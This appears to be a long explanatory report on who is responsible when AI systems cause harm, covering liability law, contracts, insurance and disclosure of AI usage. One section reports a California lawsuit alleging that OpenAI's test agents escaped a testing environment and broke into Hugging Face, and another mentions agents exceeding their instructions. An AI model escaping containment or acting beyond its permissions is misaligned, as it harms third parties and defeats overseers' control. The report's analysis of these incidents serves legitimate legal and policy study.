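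Thompson (2014) argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that responsibility is easier to assign than it looks if investigators describe the failure precisely. They may be unable to name one person who caused all the damage from an oil spill, but they may be able to name whoever skipped the usual safety checks on the well. Similarly, somebody at the software firm approved the new model, perhaps without testing it on old claims, and somebody at the insurer saw refusals rise and did nothing. Failing to predict this particular mistake would not by itself excuse either of them, since competent managers know that updates can change how software behaves.

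Some harm will still be out of proportion to any one person's fault. For those cases, Thompson proposes appointing named people in advance to oversee the whole arrangement and correct its weaknesses, so that it is clear whom to blame if they neglect the job. This is easier within one government department than across four companies, none of which has authority over all the others.

### Four grounds, tested on a refused claim

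There are at least four reasons to hold a company responsible for a harm: it controlled the risk, knew about it, can repair the harm, or profited from the activity. Suppose the tenant's burst pipe caused $4,000 of damage and the insurer wrongly refuses to pay.

Anthropic, the software firm and the insurer each have some control, and the insurer decides how carefully a claims handler checks each recommendation. Amazon's computers did not cause the mistake.

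Knowledge of the system is also divided. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while users know the setting but may never hear of the weaknesses. In this case, the insurer holds the most useful evidence in its record of refusals.

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four kinds of repair: stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing the next one. The insurer can do the first three by switching off the assistant, reopening the claim and paying the tenant with interest. It may need the software firm or Anthropic to help prevent a repeat.

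The insurer also profits most, because it keeps the $4,000 it should have paid, while its three suppliers share $2. The insurer should therefore answer to the tenant first, and can then try to recover its losses from its suppliers.

The tenant's contract with the insurer makes legal responsibility easier to assign, despite the problem of many hands. If the policy covers burst pipes, the insurer owes the money no matter who made the mistake. The tenant's main difficulty is finding out that the insurer was wrong to refuse the claim.

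### When a stranger misuses a model

Someone harmed by another person's use of a chatbot usually has no contract with the developer, the deployer or the user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that a former boyfriend had used its GPT-4o model to write false clinical reports about her. He allegedly sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026).

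The user has the most control and bears the most blame in such a case, but may have no money to pay damages. The developer can refuse requests and close accounts, unless the user runs an open-weight model on their own computer. What the developer knows depends on what its systems detect and what other people report.

The lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, depend largely on what OpenAI knew about the attacker beforehand. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the attacker's ChatGPT account over violent content but did not tell the police. The attacker later opened a second account and killed eight people in February 2026. The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the first account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*, 2026). OpenAI says the conversations did not meet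 its threshold of an imminent and credible risk. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since publicly expressed regret that nobody alerted the police.

A duty to report every suspicious account would create a different problem, because most of the people reported could be harmless. If 1,000 of a billion users were planning violence, a filter that flagged 99% of them and 0.1% of everyone else would flag 990 dangerous people and about a million harmless ones. This is a good reason not to send every flag to the police, but a weaker reason not to report an account when staff have already read the conversations and judged the threat credible, as the plaintiffs allege happened.

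| Ground | Wrongly refused claim | Model misused by a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Anthropic, the software firm and the insurer | The user; the developer, unless the model is open-weight |
| Knowledge | Mostly the insurer | The user; the developer if it detects the misuse or someone reports it |
| Ability to repair | The insurer for the tenant; its suppliers for future claims | Often nobody; the developer can best afford compensation |
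| Profit | Mostly the insurer | The developer, though perhaps only a subscription fee |

Agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal, make knowledge and control harder to establish. Reed and colleagues argue that rules based on foreseeing and controlling each risk may become unworkable when an agent's actions are unpredictable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) replies that the law requires only that a company could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Agents have already exceeded their instructions in published incidents, so a company that deploys one can hardly call the next such incident unforeseeable. This reply is convincing for familiar failures such as deleted files, but less so for a kind of harm that nobody has seen before.

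### Should whoever profits pay?

The argument for holding whoever profits responsible is that a company should not keep the gains from a risky activity while strangers bear the losses. If the company has to pay for the harm, it will include the cost in its prices, and its customers will share it. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the problem of many hands has already led to arguments for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful, and for enterprise liability, which puts the cost on the business as a whole.

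Taken literally, though, the test picks out the wrong companies. Nvidia earns far more from AI than the software firm does, but cannot prevent a claims assistant from misreading a policy. OpenAI, whose losses exceed its revenue, would owe nothing, and neither would people who benefit without profiting, such as users of a free chatbot.

Sharing the cost of harm among everyone who profits can also weaken the incentive to prevent it. Suppose only the software firm can run a $120,000 test that would prevent $300,000 of harm. If the firm, the insurer and Anthropic split the losses equally, the test saves the firm only $100,000, so the firm won't pay for it. The firm would pay for the test if it had to bear the whole loss.

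Profit is a better guide to who should fund compensation than to who is at fault. The case for making a company pay because it profited is strongest when it could also have reduced the risk. When it could not, an industry-wide fund would compensate victims without implying that every contributor had done something wrong.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives each role its own duties. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026.

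| Role | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, tell integrators about its abilities and limits, and have a copyright policy | 2 August 2025; the Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Also test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | The same dates |
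| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check data quality, keep records and design the system for human oversight | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs | The same dates as for the system |

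These duties would do little for the tenant. The Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk, but not home insurance claims, so the insurer would probably have none of the duties in the last row even after December 2027. The Act also imposes fines for breaches but does not itself compensate victims. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability to make compensation claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

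Cobbe and colleagues criticised a draft of the EU AI Act because it could have made a customer responsible for how another company had trained a model. The final version partly addresses this by placing duties on the model's developer. But a firm still takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use.

Data protection law may be more useful to the tenant. It restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects, and lets people contest them. A claims handler's approval normally takes the decision outside that rule, but perhaps not if the handler approves whatever the assistant recommends. The insurer probably has the main legal duties as the "controller" of the tenant's data. AI suppliers usually describe themselves in contracts as "processors", which have fewer duties. But Cobbe and colleagues point out that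 the EU's Court of Justice looks at who has influence over the data, whatever the contract says.

### The new Product Liability Directive

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive covers products that go on the market after that date, and makes manufacturers pay for damage from a defective product even if they were careful.

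The directive explicitly treats software, including AI that runs in the cloud, as a product. A victim can claim against the maker of the finished system and, if a defective component caused the damage, against the component's maker. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. These rules address the problem of many hands, since the victim does not have to work out exactly which company's mistake caused the harm.

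But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of private property or data, so it does not cover a purely financial loss such as a refused insurance payment. If the assistant had instead told the tenant that it was safe to switch on the electricity in a wet flat, and the tenant got a shock, the directive could apply to the software firm and perhaps to Anthropic. The insurer would not be liable as a manufacturer merely for using the assistant.

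An especially important provision for victims of misuse prevents a manufacturer from reducing what it owes on the grounds that a third party also contributed to the damage. The victim still has to show that the product was defective, and a model is not defective merely because it was useful to a criminal.

### State law in the United States

American victims depend mostly on state law and on old rules about negligence and defective products. Courts have been unwilling to let companies blame the software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that a screening-software vendor had acted as the employers' agent. An integrator may therefore have to answer directly to people it has never dealt with. Since January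 2026, California law has also barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it acted autonomously.

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, requires large developers to publish and follow safety plans, and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation. Individuals cannot use it to claim compensation for harm a model has done to them. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured.

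Other states regulate deployers. Before Colorado's 2024 AI act took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, which starts in January 2027. The new law requires businesses to tell people when AI plays a significant part in important decisions about them, and to offer an explanation and human review if the decision is unfavourable. About half the states have also adopted guidance from the national association of insurance regulators, which holds insurers responsible for decisions they make with AI from outside suppliers. Under that guidance, an American insurer in the example could not satisfy its regulator by blaming the software firm.

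Federal law has not overridden these rules. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them, and Congress has not passed a general override. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) report in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that eight state attorneys general, without waiting for federal rules, each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk.

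A central question in several American cases is whether a chatbot is a product. Florida's lawsuit of June 2026 includes two product liability claims, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, which are before a federal court in California, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a changing online service, not a tangible product. It also argues that the US Constitution protects the conversations as speech, and that the company had no duty to warn the police because it is not a licensed psychotherapist. If the court accepts the first argument, American victims will have to prove negligence, while European victims might only have to prove a defect.

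The court has not decided whether OpenAI is liable. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT into the public record. The plaintiffs have to file largely unredacted complaints by 8 December. On 17 December, Corley will hear OpenAI's request to move the cases to British Columbia.

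### *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an attack that the company's test agents carried out in July. The agents escaped from a supposedly closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company.

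California claims that OpenAI broke unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning it endangers a large part of the community. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

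California wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total would depend heavily on how the court counts violations. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both of the named OpenAI companies, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company with $10 billion in quarterly revenue. If it counted one violation for each of a million Californians who saw a misleading statement, each company would owe $2.5 billion.

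OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The problem of many hands largely doesn't arise in this case, because OpenAI trained the models, ran the tests, was best placed to monitor them and stood to profit from the research, and no integrator or customer was involved. The dispute is mostly about what OpenAI knew beforehand and whether laws written for misleading advertisements and polluting factories fit this kind of harm.

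### How contracts move the cost

Companies in a supply chain decide by contract who bears a loss, often before anyone outside the chain knows there is a risk. Cobbe and colleagues describe large AI suppliers offering smaller customers "take-it-or-leave-it" terms. These terms reject liability for what happens through the service and let the supplier change or withdraw the service at will.

Usage policies make customers responsible for some of the work of preventing harm. Anthropic's policy, as revised in September 2025, treats insurance claims as a high-risk use when the output goes to consumers, and requires a qualified person to check that output first. If the claims handler had stopped checking, Anthropic could say that its customer had broken the rules.

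An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses from a legal claim. The leading developers commonly indemnify business customers against copyright claims over a model's output. They do not usually cover claims over wrong answers, and they often require customers to indemnify them against claims that arise from the customer's use.

A liability cap limits what one company can recover from another, commonly to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose the insurer pays the software firm $200,000 a year, of which $20,000 goes to Amazon and Anthropic. The faulty update costs the insurer $2 million in compensation, legal fees and fines, on top of the claims it owed anyway. With such caps at every step, the insurer recovers $200,000 from the software firm, which recovers $20,000 from its supplier. The insurer bears 90% of the loss, the software firm 9%, and Amazon and Anthropic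 1%, even if the new model was the main cause.

These terms bind only the companies that agreed to them. The tenant can still claim the full amount from the insurer, and the EU's directive bars manufacturers from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person.

### What insurers will cover

The software firm can buy insurance against such losses, but ordinary policies may not pay. Some already cover professional mistakes or data breaches without mentioning AI. But since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them general liability clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Specialist insurers, including Munich Re and some underwriters at Lloyd's of London, sell policies that cover losses when an AI system performs badly. Insurance rarely covers deliberate wrongdoing, and many policies exclude fines.

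Insurers worry most about many customers having the same accident at once. Suppose an insurer covers 300 firms that use the same model, and expects 1% of them to lose $2 million each in a typical year. It would plan for $6 million in payments. If one bad update caused a $2 million loss at all 300 firms, the insurer would owe $600 million.

Blycha and colleagues warn that if strict liability makes deployers pay for everything their agents do, and they cannot manage or insure the risk, many will not use agents at all. That may be the right result for very dangerous uses, but deterring a small firm from using an agent to book appointments would probably prevent more benefit than harm.

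### Does concentration help?

A few large developers are easier to supervise than thousands of deployers. The European Commission can question one developer about a fault that affects every insurer using its model, and one correction may protect them all. Large developers can also afford to compensate victims, while a small software firm might go bankrupt. Cobbe and colleagues think regulators should give particular attention to the companies on which many others depend.

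The same dependence gives those companies power over their customers. A small software firm that asks Anthropic for a higher liability cap has little to offer, and might lose more by switching models than by accepting the risk. Large buyers can negotiate better terms, so the losses tend to stay with smaller firms, which are least able to bear them.

Governments may depend on the developers too. In 2026 the AI industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That did not stop California from suing OpenAI, but such dependence might make a state hesitate to seek an order that would stop a developer's work, or to switch off a model that its own hospitals use.

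Market concentration probably helps accountability when a public authority brings the case, because the authority can demand documents and does not depend on the company's services to stay in business. It makes it harder for a deployer to recover its losses from a supplier it depends on. The EU's new directive does little to correct that imbalance, because it protects injured people from unfair limits on liability but does not protect a software firm that accepted a low cap on its supplier's liability.

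## What must companies reveal about who uses their systems?

Neither EU law nor US federal law requires AI developers to publish a general account of who uses their models and for what. Most public evidence comes from reports that companies release voluntarily, such as Anthropic's Economic Index, OpenAI's Signals and Microsoft's estimates of AI use by country. Each company decides what to leave out, and OpenAI leaves out the number of users in each country. A few laws written for other purposes have forced companies to disclose information that those reports had left out.

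### The European count of ChatGPT users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. Companies that run search engines must publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. A service with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU can face stricter supervision.

OpenAI reports these figures for ChatGPT's search feature. The first was 11.2 million, according to Search Engine Land, and the latest is 185.6 million, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The two figures before the latest come from Euronews (2025) and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026).

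| Six months to | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 11.2 million | |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 269% |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 192% |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 32% |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 17% |

Growth has slowed sharply. The figures leave out people who used ChatGPT without searching the web, and some of the early rise may have come from ChatGPT searching more often rather than from new users.

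Judging by the count, Microsoft's estimates for Europe are probably too low. The EU has roughly 285 million people aged 15 to 64, so 159.1 million users would equal about 56% of them. Microsoft's highest estimate for any EU country in early 2026 was 48.4%, for Ireland. Some of OpenAI's users are outside that age range, and someone with two accounts may count twice, but OpenAI's figure also excludes everyone who used only a rival product.

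On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that it is the first AI chatbot to come under these rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). It will have to assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, children and users' mental health. It must also have a yearly outside audit, keep a public archive of its advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of its worldwide revenue.

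It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that many chats involve no web search, but argue that the chat function could still count as one of the "related systems" that OpenAI must assess. If it doesn't, the rules might cover a question about chest pain when ChatGPT looks up a website, but not when it answers from its training.

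### Documents that mostly stay private

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document their models, but mainly for regulators and integrators. The documents describe the model and its intended uses, not its actual customers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) notes that the Act requires little public disclosure beyond a summary of the training data. The code of practice that accompanies the Act only encourages companies to consider publishing more, so the public has learned almost nothing from the Act about who uses the models.

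### What Anthropic had to tell investors

Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* that it filed on 26 October 2026, was also a compelled disclosure.

Anthropic's Economic Index describes the tasks people give Claude, but not how much the company depends on particular customers. US accounting rules require a company to report any customer that provides at least a tenth of its revenue, but not to name it. Anthropic's IPO prospectus therefore reported that two customers each provided 12% of revenue in 2025, though ITPro notes that it did not name them. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

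The filing also showed that sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026 (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026, *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*). Anthropic's Economic Index leaves out requests made through other companies' clouds, so it may be missing the use behind almost half of the company's revenue.

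One company's filing can also reveal another's contracts. Smalera (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1* that a reported contract for Anthropic to spend $1.25 billion a month on computing appeared in SpaceX's filing. But this kind of disclosure depends on a company deciding to list its shares. OpenAI is still private, so the public doesn't know whether any one customer provides a tenth of its revenue.

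### How the Transparency Index scores companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers publish about their main models. The December 2025 edition was still the latest when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* covered it in October 2026.

Wan and colleagues score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern what happens after release. For instance, a company gets a point if it discloses how use of its model is split between consumers and businesses. Two researchers score every item independently, and the company can then dispute the result.

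The team contacted 23 developers. Seven submitted reports, and the team compiled reports on six others from public documents. Microsoft, Nvidia and others declined to take part. One company replied that it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The fall is only partly due to companies publishing less, because 55 of the indicators were new, others were stricter, and the group of companies had changed.

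Companies scored especially badly on use, earning on average 25% of the points for usage data and 29% for impact, which covers the products, businesses and governments that use the model. No company published detailed figures on how much people used its main model.

| Company | Total score (of 100) | Usage data (of 5) | Impact (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 4 | 6 |
| Writer | 72 | 5 | 6 |
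| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 2 |
| Google | 41 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Companies can also earn a point by admitting that they lack some information and naming who has it, so a high score does not always mean that the developer knows who uses its model. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, said they lacked details of how their customers used their models. The scores predate Anthropic's prospectus and OpenAI's study of its business customers, so both companies might score higher now.

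Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that secrecy is largely a choice. IBM's results support this, but IBM probably had fewer commercial secrets to protect than frontier developers, since it estimates that its model cost only about $10 million to build.

### Little research on deployed systems

Companies also publish little research on how their systems behave in everyday use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five AI companies and six US universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on pre-release work, such as testing models and training them to behave as intended. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

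The universities' share was only 6%, so commercial incentives cannot be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues point out that academics rarely have access to data on deployed systems. Their figures come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, which miss studies that mention a medical use only in the main text. They could not count companies' unpublished research, and their data end before OpenAI published its large usage studies.

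### Common usage statistics

Governments could require developers and hosts to publish how many users and business customers they have in each country and industry, using the same definitions. This would help settle a disagreement between Microsoft and OpenAI about whether the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries is widening. Hosts would have to report too because Anthropic, for example, cannot see the requests that run on Amazon's service.

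Country totals would be easy for a large developer to produce, since OpenAI already reports a user total for the EU twice a year. Totals by industry would be harder. Anthropic may know that a customer is a software firm, but not that the firm's product serves 300 insurers, so integrators like this firm would have to report as well. Adding developers' totals together would still double-count people who use both ChatGPT and Gemini, and surveys would remain the only way to correct for this.

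### Access for outside researchers

Usage statistics don't show whether a system's answers were good. Researchers have to study real conversations to learn how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, or whether a developer's software sorts messages correctly.

Once OpenAI's new duties under the DSA apply, approved researchers can request data to study major risks in the EU and to check whether OpenAI's precautions work. Other researchers can collect whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT, but this will probably be of little use because most chats are private. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using the approved-researcher procedure to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites.

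Companies would have to prepare and protect the data, which could also give victims grounds to sue. Strauss and colleagues therefore suggest "safe harbours", rules that limit the liability of companies that share data with researchers. A safe harbour would need narrow wording, or it could protect a company from lawsuits by people whose injuries the research uncovers.

### Incident reports and registers

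Incident reports, combined with usage statistics, could show how often AI systems cause harm. The EU and California already require large developers to report some serious incidents to the authorities. Extending this duty to deployers would cover failures that developers cannot see, such as wrongly refused insurance claims. The main drawback, besides staff time, is that a company that looks hard for failures will report more of them and appear less safe. US aviation has a similar problem with pilots' mistakes, and reduces it by keeping voluntary reports confidential and often waiving penalties.

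A public register of high-stakes deployments would list the organisations that use AI to help decide matters such as insurance claims, job applications and welfare benefits, and the model each system uses. The tenant in the insurance example could find out that the insurer used Claude, and regulators could see how many insurers depended on the same model. The EU's AI Act provides for public authorities to register their use of many high-risk systems, but most private companies have no such duty.

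Keeping a register accurate might cost more than setting it up, because integrators can change models every few months. Organisations may also be slow to comply, as British government departments were when they were required to record their algorithmic tools.

### Identity checks on large customers

Banks have to verify who their customers are, and governments could require the same of companies that sell large amounts of API access or computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Identity checks would help show who is behind large accounts and who rents enough computing power to run the biggest open-weight models.

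The cost of checking customers depends on how many the rule covers. Suppose checking a large customer costs $500 and an automated check of a small one costs $5. Anthropic could check its 11,900 largest customers for about $6 million, or 0.02% of the $26.1 billion in revenue that Sacra reports from them over a year. Checking its 40 million smaller customers would cost $200 million, or about 2% of the revenue from them.

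Checking only large customers would miss many of the people investigators most want to find, because a scam or influence campaign may need only a few ordinary subscriptions. A reseller could also pass the check while hiding its own customers, unless it were required to check them too. A cloud company that knows who rents its machines may not know which model those customers run.

### Privacy and trade secrets

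People tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal problems and employers' plans, so any disclosure rule has to protect what they write. A company can produce statistics without anyone reading the messages, by using software to sort them and publishing only combined results.

Combined figures can still reveal confidential information about a single customer. Suppose five hospitals in a small country use a total of 100 million tokens a month, and one uses 90 million. The other four could estimate the largest hospital's use from the published total, even if the rules required groups of at least five. Statistical agencies therefore often withhold a figure when one contributor dominates it. They may have to withhold a second figure too, or readers could work out the first by subtracting the published figures from the national total.

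These protections make the data less useful for small groups. OpenAI leaves countries with too little data out of its rankings, so a rule that copied this approach would reveal least about places where few people use AI.

Secure access works better for questions that need individual records. Researchers work on a protected computer system, and staff check the results before they leave it. Some national statistics offices already provide tax and health records this way. The process is slow and expensive. A company that ran its own system could also delay studies it disliked, so an independent body would be a better operator.

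Chatterji and colleagues included only a random sample of OpenAI's public-company customers in their study of ChatGPT Enterprise, to protect trade secrets. That concern is reasonable for customers' names and prices, which a rival could use to win them over. It is less convincing for totals, since Anthropic has now disclosed how many large customers it has. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies, which compete with it, have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". Some of its strongest competitors therefore already have information that its customers and outside researchers lack.

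### Small firms and state surveillance

A reporting duty that takes 200 hours a year would barely affect OpenAI, but would be a serious burden for a software firm with five employees. The DSA spares small firms its strictest duties, which apply only above 45 million users. But the number of users is a poor measure of risk. The claims assistant in the insurance example has 15,000 users, far below that threshold, yet its mistakes could cost families thousands of dollars. A rule based on the kind of decision a system is used for would cover it, and a short standard form could reduce the hours spent on reporting.

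Identity records and stored conversations could also help a government find its critics or a journalist's sources. Aggregation doesn't prevent this, because the company still holds the original records and the government may be able to demand them. Collecting less data, deleting it sooner and requiring a court order would give more protection. Published totals by country and industry pose little of this risk, so the objection is much stronger against identity checks than against usage statistics.

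Governments also withhold information about AI. According to The Information, the Trump administration was refusing in early November 2026 to release information on its framework for testing new models. Companies have reason to be wary of giving data to a government that won't explain how it uses that data, and outsiders cannot judge whether the tests make anyone safer. The government could publish how many models it has tested and how often it has asked a company to delay a release, without revealing what the tests contain.
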